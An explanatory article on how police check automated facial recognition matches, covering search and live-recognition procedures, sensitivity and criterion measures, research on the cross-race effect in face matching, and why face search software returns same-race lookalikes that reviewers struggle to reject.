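# Human review of automated face matches in policing: the cross-race effect and the protocols that could correct it

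## How police search for a face and check the result

Facial recognition software scores how similar two photographed faces are. Police use it mainly to identify unknown people, by searching a picture of the person, often from a security camera, against photographs of people whose names they already have. The software makes mistakes, so police departments commonly require a person to review its result before anyone acts on it. Will the reviewer notice if the software has picked the wrong person, and does that depend on the race of the reviewer and of the person in the photograph?

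The cross-race effect is people's lower accuracy with faces of a race other than their own. It depends on the race of both the viewer and the face, so one person may find two photographs harder to tell apart than a colleague does. The software can also make more errors with some races than others. In December 2025 the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the officials who oversee forces in England and Wales, acknowledged that the national search tool was in some circumstances more likely to mismatch Black and Asian people than white people. If both problems arise in the same search, the human check is least reliable where the software is most likely to be wrong. Few experiments have tested this on real software output, and much of the argument relies on studies of related tasks, such as remembering a face or comparing photographs in a laboratory.

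### A search after a crime

Every police force in England and Wales searches for faces after crimes, and together they run thousands of searches a month, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The New York City Police Department has run such searches since 2011 and sets out its procedure in the policy document *Facial Recognition* (2026).

Detectives collect footage from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media and pick out an image of the face they want to identify, called the probe image. In New York the detective sends it, with a case number, to a specialist unit. Staff there confirm that the department permits a search for this purpose, then choose the best of the submitted images or ask for better ones. They may crop, rotate or brighten the probe image, but they may not alter the face.

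The software compares the probe with a gallery, a database of photographs of known people. The NYPD's gallery holds arrest and parole photographs, except those from arrests a court has sealed. British forces search the custody photographs they share through the Police National Database. An offender the police have never photographed will not be in the gallery, but people who look like that offender may well be.

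The software computes a template, a set of numbers that represents facial features, for each face. It then compares two templates to compute a similarity score. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that the two photographs show the same person.

Two settings determine which faces the software returns as the candidate list, according to the National Physical Laboratory, or NPL (2025), which tests the software British police use. They are the number of top matches to return and the threshold, which is the score a gallery face must exceed to be reported. The American standards agency, NIST (2021), calls a search with a threshold of zero an "investigation" and a search with a higher threshold an "identification". With a threshold of zero, the software always returns a full list, however weak the best resemblance. At most one person on the list can be the person in the probe, and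 if the gallery does not contain that person, every candidate is wrong.

A reviewer then goes through the candidates. The NYPD tells its staff to compare each candidate's features, such as the eyes, ears, nose, hairline, scars and tattoos, with those in the probe. If one candidate seems right, the requesting detective runs a background check, other members of the unit look at the comparison, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The detective receives a report with a notice that the match is not probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. Staff may not always follow these steps. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a news post by a company that sells face comparison software, reported that a third of about 26,000 NYPD searches had not gone through the supervisor's check.

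The British procedure has fewer stages. A trained operator decides whether the list contains a match and passes any match to the investigating officer, who compares the faces again and considers the other evidence. In both countries the investigator is supposed to find evidence beyond the resemblance before making an arrest. A bank record or an alibi can show that a match is wrong even when the faces look similar, whereas comparing the same two photographs again just adds another opinion about how alike they are.

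### One-to-one and one-to-many comparison

Face unlock on a phone and automated passport gates both perform one-to-one verification. At the gate, the software compares a new picture of the traveller with one stored picture to test the identity the traveller has claimed. A police search is one-to-many. Nobody has claimed an identity, so the software compares the probe with the whole gallery.

Searching a larger gallery makes a false match more likely. Suppose the software has a false match rate of one in 100,000, meaning that one in every 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people scores above its threshold. A passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, would seldom produce a false match, but a search of a million photographs would produce about ten. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that one-to-many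 searches need a higher threshold than one-to-one comparisons to give the same protection against a false match.

Passport officers and police reviewers also see different kinds of case. A passport gate sends an officer the travellers whose scores were too low, according to *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop of researchers and practitioners. Many of these travellers are genuine, but their appearance has changed. A police reviewer gets the faces with the highest scores, and in a gallery of millions those include both the right person and strangers who look very similar.

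The reviewer compares each candidate on the list with the probe image and decides whether the two show the same person. Psychologists call this face matching. Unlike an eyewitness at a lineup, the reviewer has both pictures in view and does not rely on memory. Matching strangers' faces is much harder than recognising friends and relatives, which people do so easily that they tend to expect matching to be easy too. White and colleagues report that passport officers and university students both got one in five decisions wrong on one standard test, even though the photographs were of good quality and taken on the same day.

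### Live recognition in the street

In live facial recognition, the police first draw up a watchlist of people whom they or the courts want to find. A camera on a van or lamppost then scans the faces of passers-by. When the similarity score between a passer-by's face and a watchlist photograph exceeds the threshold, nearby officers receive an alert with both pictures. An officer on the street decides whether to approach the person, with help from the system's operator if necessary. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the shared vocabulary of forces in England and Wales, calls this step "adjudication". The officer should allow for conditions that could have caused a false alert, such as glare or the passer-by looking down.

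The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one such alert, which reached an officer in a control van in Victoria. Officers on the street approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

A reviewer at a desk can set the pictures aside and ask a colleague, but a street officer has only seconds, or minutes at best, to decide before the passer-by is out of reach. The street officer can question the person, however, so a mistaken alert can end in a short conversation. But the software has already singled that person out. Sociologists quoted in Computer Weekly argue that officers in this position act more like intermediaries, interpreting a suspicion that began with the computer.

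The false-alert rate depends on whether it is calculated per passer-by or per person flagged. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2021), submitted as evidence to a parliamentary committee, compares two evaluations of live recognition in London. The Metropolitan Police divided the number of false alerts by the number of people who had walked past the camera and got 0.1%. Researchers at the University of Essex divided it by the number of people the software had flagged and got 80%. The Essex figure is more relevant to the officer, who judges only the people flagged. Newer software does better. The British government now puts the chance of a false alert at no more than 1 in 6,000 per passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000, but an officer cannot use that rate to judge how far to trust an alert.

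Some forces also use a phone app that falls between the two methods. An officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and the app immediately compares the picture with those in a gallery.

### Reviewers and examiners

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from the American body that drafts rules for forensic science, divides facial comparison into assessment, review and examination, in order of increasing rigor. Assessment is a quick comparison, often made in real time and without a written record. The street officer's decision fits that description. Review typically produces leads for investigators, and examination typically supports testimony in court.

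A reviewer checks what the software returns, often quickly and with little training. An examiner is a forensic specialist who compares two faces slowly, feature by feature, and records the reasons for the conclusion. OSAC recommends feature-by-feature comparison at every level. A second person should verify an examination, but this step is optional in review and rare in assessment.

Job titles don't reliably show which of these a department employs. The NYPD has "facial recognition investigators", the British government refers to "specially trained" operators, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, *Investigative Searches*, allows only trained "facial reviewers" to run a search. All of them do the reviewer's job. Their training may help, but results from examiners who had ample time or from untrained volunteers do not automatically apply to them.

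### Why departments rely on the check

Police departments call a match a lead, meaning a reason to look further into someone, rather than proof. They rely on people to catch the software's errors. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy*, for example, allows staff to give other agencies a search result "only as an investigative lead".

Departments also rely on human review to answer the charge of racial bias. The NYPD accepts that some studies found software less accurate for certain groups, including African Americans and Asian Americans. It replies that the software has improved and that several people review every match, and concludes that its safeguards "effectively" mitigate any risk. The British government makes a similar case in *Police use of facial recognition*. Its testers had found that the algorithm on the Police National Database was, in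 limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong faces from some demographic groups. The government responds that an operator and the investigating officer each look at the results. This reasoning holds only if reviewers are reasonably good at rejecting wrong candidates from those groups. Neither document contains a figure for how often reviewers reject a wrong candidate of any race.

In their evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues called human intervention necessary but not sufficient. They had tested staff who used the software in their daily work and found errors in half of the decisions on lists of just eight faces. They also doubted that calling a match a "lead" removes the danger, because an early mistake can bias how investigators interpret later evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police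 inspectors in England and Wales met officers who did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the United States at over a dozen. In most of the known cases, police had received a "lead only" warning, according to the civil liberties group ACLU of Maryland.

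### Measuring how well a reviewer does

A single accuracy figure can mislead. A reviewer who answers "same" to every pair never misses an offender and also accepts every innocent lookalike. Researchers therefore record two rates. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same". The false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same". From these they calculate sensitivity, written d′, and criterion, written c:

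d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The formulas are based on the idea that every pair gives the reviewer some impression of resemblance, which is stronger on average when the two photographs show the same person. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of pair, and a sensitivity of zero means the reviewer is guessing. Criterion measures how much resemblance the reviewer requires before answering "same". Zero is neutral, a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to say "same", and a negative value means the reviewer is ready to say it.

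A reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false acceptances has a sensitivity of about 1.68 (0.84 + 0.84) and a criterion of 0. If false acceptances rise to 30% while hits stay at 80%, sensitivity falls to about 1.37 and criterion to about −0.16, because z(30%) is about −0.52. The reviewer now wrongly matches 30 of every 100 innocent people to the probe, instead of 20.

Both changes contribute to those ten extra people, as one can see by letting each happen alone:

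| Reviewer | Hits | False acceptances | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Only sensitivity falls | 75% | 25% | 1.37 | 0 |
| Only criterion falls | 84% | 25% | 1.68 | −0.16 |
| Both fall | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

When sensitivity falls, the reviewer is worse at telling people apart, which puts the innocent person in more danger and causes the police to miss more offenders. If the criterion falls instead, the reviewer tells people apart as well as before but accepts less resemblance as a match, so the police catch a few more offenders but the innocent person is in more danger.

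Real reviewers can instead lean toward answering "different". Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, most of which showed different people whom commercial software had mistaken for one another. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the least similar of these mistaken pairs and correctly accepted 67% of the same-person pairs, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.46. The positive c means they were cautious about saying "same". That caution protects innocent people, but the design may have encouraged it, since nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

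The cross-race effect could lower sensitivity, making reviewers less able to tell faces of another race apart, or it could lower their criterion, so that they accept a weaker resemblance as a match. A department could correct a low criterion by telling reviewers to require a closer resemblance before they say "same", though they might then miss some offenders. That instruction would not improve reviewers' ability to tell the faces apart.

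## How much harder other-race faces are to tell apart

Psychologists first studied the cross-race effect in memory, because of the harm it could do in eyewitness cases. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) describes the case of the Quincy Five, five Black men whom five white eyewitnesses wrongly identified as the culprits in a robbery and murder in Florida. When one of the men went on trial in the early 1970s, the defence called a psychologist to testify about identification across races. The court refused to hear the evidence, partly because so little research existed. The only study published in the previous decade, by Malpass and Kravitz in 1969, found that people remember faces of their own race better than faces of another.

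Researchers have since repeated that kind of experiment hundreds of times. Far fewer have tested people who can see both photographs at once, as a police reviewer can.

### Memory for faces

In the usual memory experiment, volunteers look at a series of faces one at a time. Later they see a longer series that mixes these faces with new ones, and say whether they have seen each one before. A "yes" to an old face is a hit and a "yes" to a new face is a false alarm, so researchers can calculate sensitivity and criterion as they do for pairs of photographs.

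Meissner and Brigham pooled 91 samples from 39 articles, with almost 5,000 participants. They measured the gap between own-race and other-race faces in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With other-race faces, participants had fewer hits (0.24), more false alarms (0.39) and lower sensitivity (0.82). They also answered "yes" to faces that felt less familiar, a criterion shift of 0.30. The gap is largest for sensitivity because it reflects both misses and false alarms.

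Meissner and Brigham also expressed the results as odds: the odds of recognising a face seen before were 1.4 times as high for own-race faces as for other-race faces, and the odds of wrongly "recognising" a new face were 1.56 times as high for other-race faces. At those ratios, someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms for own-race faces would have about 74% hits and 28% false alarms for other-race faces. Their sensitivity would fall from 1.68 to about 1.23, while their criterion would hardly change.

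The criterion result is the least certain of the four. Researchers had calculated a criterion for each participant in only six studies, so Meissner and Brigham estimated most of the criterion values from each study's average rates. The shift in criterion explained 1% of the variation in the results, compared with 15% for sensitivity.

Lee and Penrod (2022), in *Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification*, repeated the analysis with 159 articles from 1969 to 2021, covering nearly 25,000 participants. They found moderate effects on all four measures, in the same directions as before, and their checks for publication bias did not undermine the result. The effect had not weakened as societies became more diverse.

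The size of the cross-race effect depends on the conditions. In Meissner and Brigham's analysis, the effect grew when participants had less time to study each face, mainly because they made more false alarms. A longer wait before the test made people more willing to say they recognized other-race faces. Haste might affect police reviewers in a similar way, but there is no such wait when both photographs stay on the screen.

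### Comparing two photographs

In a memory test, a person may take in a face poorly, forget its details, or misjudge how familiar it feels. A reviewer who can look back at the probe image largely avoids the last two problems, so the cross-race effect could be smaller in matching than in memory.

The cross-race effect could also be larger for reviewers than in memory studies. In 72% of the samples that Meissner and Brigham pooled, participants saw the same photograph at study and at test, so they could succeed by remembering the picture. A reviewer compares different photographs of what may be one person, and the effect on both hits and false alarms was larger in the memory studies that changed the photograph. Reviewers also apply a different criterion, since they judge how alike two faces look rather than how familiar a face seems. The odds ratio of 1.56 for false alarms in memory studies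 therefore cannot be used to estimate how many more innocent people a reviewer would accept as matches.

In 2011, Megreya, White and Burton tested for the effect without the memory test. Viewers in Britain and Egypt saw a target face alongside an array of faces and decided whether the target was in the array. Both groups did worse with faces of the other race, but Kokje, Bindemann and Megreya (2018) point out in *Cross-race correlations in the abilities to match unfamiliar faces* that they made different mistakes. White British viewers were more likely to pick a wrong person from the Arab arrays, while Egyptian viewers were more likely to decide that a white target was absent.

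Kokje and colleagues then tested 40 white students in Britain and 34 Arab students in Egypt, none of whom had spent more than three months in a country where the other group was the majority. The students judged 200 pairs of photographs. The photographs were easy to compare because each face looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression, and the two photographs in a same-person pair had been taken minutes apart. Accuracy was 87.5% for own-race pairs and 82.7% for other-race pairs, which means over a third more errors on other-race pairs. The accuracy gap was larger for pairs that showed different people. In a second experiment, the students searched for a target in an array of ten faces, which is closer to reading a candidate list, and both groups again did worse with the other race.

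The gap can be much wider with more varied photographs. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, tested 70 white and 70 Asian students at the University of York. The Asian students had grown up in East Asia and had spent an average of 13 months in Britain. Each student judged 90 pairs of photographs of Asian men, 90 of white men and 90 of Black men, with no time limit. Half the pairs showed the same person. The table gives the average rates and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them.

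| Faces | Viewers | Hits | False acceptances | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Asian | 68% | 25% | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Asian | White | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| White | White | 74% | 21% | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| White | Asian | 69% | 25% | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| Black | White | 69% | 21% | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| Black | Asian | 66% | 24% | 1.12 | 0.15 |

Shown the same photographs of Asian men, white students mistook 37% of different-person pairs for the same person, and Asian students mistook 25%. The white students' sensitivity (their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones) was less than half that of the Asian students. The two groups had almost the same criterion, meaning they were about equally inclined to call a pair a match. The Asian students did worse on white faces, but by a much smaller margin.

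The safest comparison is between two groups of viewers looking at the same photographs, because one set of photographs may be harder than another. Wang and colleagues could detect a cross-race effect in the Asian students only because the white students found the Asian pairs much harder than the white ones. The Asian students did about equally well with both, which on its own would have suggested no effect. Several earlier matching studies tested viewers of only one race, so their results could reflect the difficulty of the photographs.

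People find it harder to tell other-race faces apart, and also harder to recognize when different photographs show the same other-race person. Wang and colleagues gave the students 20 photographs of two men and asked them to make a pile for each person. The correct number of piles was two, but White students made an average of 5.8 from the white faces and 7.5 from the Asian faces, and Asian students made 5.3 from the Asian faces and 6.5 from the white. Both groups also put different men in the same pile more often when the faces were of the other race. A reviewer with the same difficulty would miss some true matches and accept some false ones.

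Viewers' loss of sensitivity with other-race faces shows up more consistently than any greater readiness to say "same". Wang and colleagues found that both groups of viewers said "same" about equally often, whatever the race of the faces. But in a 2009 experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, white British viewers leaned towards "same" for pairs of Arab faces, including pairs that showed two different people.

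Neither experiment included Black viewers, although much of the concern about police searches involves Black suspects. *Investigating the other race effect* (*Visual Cognition*, 2023) was by its own account the first matching study to test Black and white viewers on both Black and white faces. In the study, 100 white and 95 Black UK residents each judged 40 pairs of photographs of foreign celebrities, in natural poses and lighting, on a seven-point scale from "definitely not the same person" to "definitely the same person". The researchers scored accuracy as the chance that a viewer would rate a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

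Black viewers scored 0.87 with Black faces and 0.83 with white faces. White viewers scored 0.81 with both. The researchers concluded that they had only partial support for the cross-race effect, since only one group did better with its own race. But the equal scores don't rule out an effect among white viewers. If the Black faces were the easier set, white viewers should have scored higher with them, and a cross-race effect could have cancelled out that advantage. On the same photographs, Black viewers outscored white viewers by 0.02 with white faces and by 0.06 with Black faces. The 0.04 difference between those gaps is a small cross-race effect, but the design can't establish which group it came from.

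Other matching results are also inconsistent. The same article cites a 2021 experiment by Havard in which Asian viewers showed the effect only with same-person pairs and white viewers only with different-person pairs. In 2022, Mallick and colleagues found no effect with ordinary photographs of white and East Asian faces. Their participants were at an American university, and experience with both groups may have narrowed the gap. Researchers may also have left studies that found no effect unpublished.

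These experiments show that the cross-race effect can occur even when people don't have to remember a face. The gap in false acceptances ranged from zero to about 12 percentage points, depending on the people and the photographs. All the participants were students or ordinary volunteers, and none of the experiments used lookalikes that software had picked from a large gallery.

### Race, familiarity and confidence

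Familiarity affects how well people recognise a face far more than race does. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (Zhou, Burton and Jenkins, 2021) compared the two in two memory experiments with Black and white students in Britain. The students studied photographs of Black and white celebrities and strangers, then picked out the faces they had seen from a longer series. The first experiment tested them with the same photographs, and the second with new photographs of the same people.

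With new photographs, sensitivity was 2.41 for familiar faces and 0.62 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of 1.79. The difference between own-race and other-race faces was 0.35, about a fifth as large. Zhou and colleagues report a ratio of around 30 to 1 because they compared the share of variation each factor explained. That measure grows with the square of a difference, so a factor that changes sensitivity five times as much explains roughly 25 times as much variation. In the experiment that repeated the photographs, familiarity changed sensitivity nearly four times as much as race did.

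A police reviewer almost never knows the person in the probe image, so the relevant figures are those for unfamiliar faces. When tested with new photographs, the students recognised 40% of the unfamiliar own-race faces they had studied and 38% of the other-race ones, with false alarm rates of 18% and 23%. Sensitivity was poor for both, and about a third lower for other-race faces (0.48) than for own-race faces (0.76). These were memory scores, so a reviewer who can see both pictures should do better overall. Even so, the results show that assigning a reviewer of the same race as the suspect would not make an unfamiliar face easy.

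Zhou and colleagues also asked the students how well they expected to do. They had some idea that they were worse with other-race faces, but underestimated how much worse. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 84% for own-race faces and 83% for other-race faces, while their accuracy was 75% and 71%. They overrated themselves most with unfamiliar faces, where they were 76% confident and 60% correct.

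The students judged other people's accuracy differently from their own. In the first experiment they estimated that 79% of people would answer correctly about a face of their own race and 65% about a face of another race. The true figures were 88% and 84%, so they expected a gap of 14 points when the actual gap was four. A reviewer could therefore accept that the cross-race effect exists and still not allow for it in a particular decision. If reviewers' confidence follows the same pattern when they compare photographs, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, asking how confident they feel would be a weak safeguard.

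### Experience and social categorisation

Psychologists have two main explanations for the cross-race effect. The first is perceptual experience. People see many faces of their own race and learn which differences distinguish one person from another. Those differences may be less useful for telling apart faces of another race, so looking just as carefully gives the viewer less information.

The second explanation is social categorisation, in which a viewer first notices that a face belongs to another group and then pays less attention to the features that distinguish it. On this account, the viewer may be able to tell the faces apart but lacks a reason to make the effort.

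Childhood experience seems to matter a great deal. Sangrigoli and colleagues found in 2005 that Korean adults who were adopted by white families at ages four to nine recognised white faces better than Korean ones. In 2019 McKone and colleagues found that adults in Australia who had more contact with another race tended to show a smaller cross-race effect, especially if the contact came before the age of 12.

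General contact with another group is more weakly linked to recognising its faces. Meissner and Brigham found that people's own reports of contact explained only about 2% of the variation in how well they recognised other-race faces. Such reports are crude, and a person can work beside members of another group without needing to tell many strangers apart. Practice at telling individuals apart might matter more. In a 1998 study by Li, Dunning and Malpass, white basketball fans, who had learned to distinguish many Black players, recognised Black faces better than white people who did not follow the sport. Among the Asian students in York, those who had lived in Britain longer showed a smaller cross-race effect in matching, but not in the pile-sorting task.

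People usually perceive an upright face partly through the arrangement of its features, which is known as configural processing. Utz and Carbon (2026), in *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion*, tested whether this differs for other-race faces. They used faces whose eyes and mouth they had turned upside down. Such a face looks grotesque when upright but surprisingly normal when the whole picture is inverted. By rotating own-race and other-race faces in steps, they found evidence that people rely less on the arrangement of features when the face is of another race. This fits the idea that people develop the skill mainly by seeing faces of their own group.

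The social account has some direct support. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2007 that people remembered faces better when told the faces belonged to their own group, even though all the faces were of one race. Two later teams failed to repeat the result. In a 2016 study by Marsh and colleagues, people with both Latino and white backgrounds showed a cross-race effect after being reminded of their Latino identity, but not after being reminded of their white identity. Their lifetime experience of faces was the same in both conditions.

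Prejudice is a poor explanation on its own. Meissner and Brigham found practically no correlation between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces (−0.01). More prejudiced people did report less contact with other races, so attitudes might still affect recognition indirectly. Trawiński, Aslanian and Cheung (2021), in *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, tested 53 white students in Abu Dhabi. Students with more experience of Asian people, and those with better face recognition in general, remembered Asian faces better. But students with more positive automatic associations with Asian people remembered Asian faces less well, mainly among those who were good at recognising faces.

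Wang and colleagues consider their matching results evidence against social categorisation. Students who were good at matching faces of their own race were usually good at matching others. The correlations between own-race and other-race sensitivity ran from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect, and Kokje and colleagues found similar or higher correlations. Pairs that were hard for white viewers also tended to be hard for Asian viewers. Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns would be hard to explain if people used one process for their own race and a different one for others. The students also did not spend consistently longer on own-race faces, as they should have if they were making less effort with other-race faces.

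The correlations are weaker evidence against the social account than that argument implies. A lack of interest could lower everyone's score with other-race faces by a few points, and the best matchers would still score highest. The timing evidence counts more strongly against the social account, although in the second memory experiment by Zhou and colleagues people did study other-race faces for slightly less time than own-race faces (5.5 seconds compared with 5.8). Many psychologists now combine the two accounts. In one such theory, the categorisation-individuation model, people need both the experience to see the differences between faces and the motivation to look for them.

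The remedy depends on whether the cross-race effect comes from a lack of motivation or a lack of experience. If the cause is motivation, a police department could tell reviewers to attend to individual features in other-race faces, and the improvement should be quick and cheap. Hugenberg, Miller and Claypool reported in 2007 that motivating people in this way removed the effect in memory. If the cause is experience, such instructions will achieve little. The department would need reviewers who grew up with varied faces, or training that teaches the right differences, and it would have to test whether the training worked. The matching evidence favours experience, since people could look at the photographs for as long as they liked and still did worse with other-race faces.

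Whichever account is right, the correlations mean that a department that picked reviewers for their skill with own-race faces would probably get people who were also better than average with other-race faces. Those reviewers could still be worse with other-race faces than with own-race faces.

### Majority and minority viewers

Most of the data come from white participants, who also show the strongest effect. In Meissner and Brigham's analysis, white participants' sensitivity was 1.06 standard deviations lower with other-race faces, compared with 0.66 for Black participants. Hits fell by about the same amount in both groups, but the effect on false alarms was 0.62 for white participants and 0.15 for Black participants. The difference in false alarms was the only one between the groups that remained significant under a stricter statistical test.

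In *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, Töredi, Mansour and colleagues classified the studies in Lee and Penrod's analysis by whether participants belonged to a racial minority where they lived. When white people in the majority looked at minority faces, 93% of the studies found a cross-race effect. When members of a minority looked at white faces, 52% of studies found the effect for Black participants, 59% for Asian participants and 40% for a small mixed group of others. This count is a rough measure, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, but the difference is large.

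More contact is the obvious reason why members of a small minority might show a smaller cross-race effect with majority faces. They see those faces at school, at work and on television, while people in the majority may seldom meet members of that minority. Two studies that Töredi and colleagues discuss fit this explanation. Asian people who had recently moved to Australia or Canada showed the effect with white faces, but those who had grown up there did not. Töredi and colleagues suspect that social pressure also contributes, since misidentifying someone may have worse consequences for a member of a minority, but the evidence for that is thin. In 2020 Vingilis-Jaremko and colleagues tested the idea directly in three experiments, and every group showed a cross-race effect. People recognised majority faces somewhat better than the faces of another minority, but this difference appeared only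 when the researchers combined the experiments.

Racial categories are more varied than the experiments make them look. Chiroro and colleagues found in 2008 that white South Africans recognised white South African faces better than Black South African ones, but had no such advantage with white American faces. Black South Africans likewise had an advantage only with Black faces from their own country. A reviewer may therefore be helped less by sharing a suspect's broad race than by having grown up among people who look like the suspect.

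According to 2021 figures cited by Töredi and colleagues, 85% of Metropolitan Police officers were white. If the force's reviewers have a similar racial makeup, most cross-race checks in London pair a white reviewer with a minority candidate. In memory experiments, false alarms rise most with that pairing. The York students showed the same asymmetry when matching Asian faces, but the 2023 matching experiment with Black faces did not find it.

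## Why face search software produces lookalikes that are hard to reject

Police face search software selects photographs for their resemblance to the probe image, whereas researchers chose the photographs in the matching experiments described so far. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the candidate list consists of the strangers, out of perhaps millions, who look most like that person. They are usually of the same race and sex and of a similar age, so the reviewer has to tell apart people within one group, which the cross-race effect makes harder.

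### Why the candidates share the probe's race and sex

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) used five commercial face recognition algorithms to compare photographs of 333 volunteers, most of them Black or white. All five produced higher similarity scores for strangers who shared a race and sex than for strangers who differed in both. An iris recognition algorithm tested on the same volunteers showed no such pattern.

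Race and sex accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the face scores (6% to 14% across the five algorithms). Even that share matters because a search returns only the highest scores in the gallery, and a modest rise in a group's average makes very high scores much more common. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and strangers of the same race and sex score one standard deviation higher on average than other strangers. A score at least four standard deviations above the other strangers' average is then about 43 times as likely for a same-group pair.

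Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022), in *Feature Vector Clustering*, reported that 80% of the false matches in face recognition were between people of the same race and sex, while false matches in iris recognition were random with respect to race and sex. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) shows that one algorithm also produced far more false matches between strangers of similar age than between strangers decades apart in age.

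Face search software filters out most candidates whose race or sex differs from that of the person in the probe image, so a reviewer can seldom reject a candidate on those grounds. By contrast, if an iris search returned a young white woman in place of an elderly Black man, anyone who looked at their photographs would spot the mistake. Reviewers of face searches have to rely on the finer details that distinguish members of the same group, which people pick up less well in faces of another race.

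A larger gallery produces closer lookalikes. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) compared searches of 1.6 million and 12 million people and noted that wrong candidates tend to score higher in the larger gallery, which contains more similar people. In searches of 12 million police photographs, NIST's Patrick Grother traced very high scores for apparently wrong candidates to twins, siblings and people whose photographs the police had filed under two names. Better cameras would not solve this problem. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly from anatomical similarity between faces and occur even with pristine photographs.

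The make-up of the gallery also affects who is at risk. If most of the photographs show members of one group, an innocent member of that group has more potential lookalikes in the gallery. Howard and colleagues raised this concern about police galleries in which African American men are the majority.

Developers might be able to make the candidates less alike. Vemury and colleagues identified the parts of a face template that grouped people by race and sex, removed them and ran the comparisons again. This reduced the differences in false match rates between groups for both algorithms they tried, including for people whose photographs they had not used to decide what to remove. They also examined two short candidate lists. The change replaced the candidates in one list with others who were also broadly alike, but it produced a mixed set in the other, which a reviewer should find easier to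 reject. They did not test reviewers on the new lists. In the earlier experiment by Howard and colleagues, however, removing this information made the scores for same-person and different-person pairs less distinct.

### How often untrained reviewers accept the lookalikes

Edakoth and colleagues measured how people judge the software's mistaken matches. The 8.5% of false acceptances reported earlier came from the easiest of three sets of lookalikes. The software had scored the pairs in the other two sets as more alike.

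To build the sets, the researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons between different people. Each algorithm uses its own scale, so scores from different algorithms can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore found the thresholds at which each algorithm would falsely match one pair in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds marked off three bands of increasing similarity. After removing twins, they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added three pairs that showed the same person.

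Each volunteer judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, in random order and with no time limit. The volunteers did not see the similarity scores or know what the software had decided, both of which can influence a reviewer. Their results for the three bands were:

| Software's false match rate | False acceptances | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
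| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle false acceptance rate can be calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion. Most of the deterioration came in the strictest band, where the volunteers accepted about one lookalike in five. Those pairs were harder than the ones in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test whose short versions yield a sensitivity of 1.64 to 1.75. That test's designers also began with software, but then had people choose among the pairs.

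The criterion also fell, probably because the closer lookalikes resembled each other more, rather than because the volunteers became readier to say "same". The volunteers saw the three bands mixed together and had no reason to change their standard from one pair to the next. The same-person pairs were common to all three bands, so the hit rate was 67% throughout. When hits stay fixed and false acceptances rise, the formulas lower the criterion by exactly half the fall in sensitivity. Here the criterion fell by 0.28 and sensitivity by 0.57.

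The results also show that the software and the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The more similar the algorithm rated two strangers' faces, the more often people mistook them for the same person. This makes human review less useful as a second check, which works best when its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict thresholds could therefore increase the risk in police work. But a strict threshold also removes most false matches before a reviewer sees them. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the lowest band, 90 in the middle one and nine in the highest. At the rates in the table, reviewers would accept about 77, nine and two of these. A department that raised its threshold to exclude the lower two bands would cut the number of wrong matches accepted from about 88 to two. Innocent people would be safer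 overall, although reviewers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

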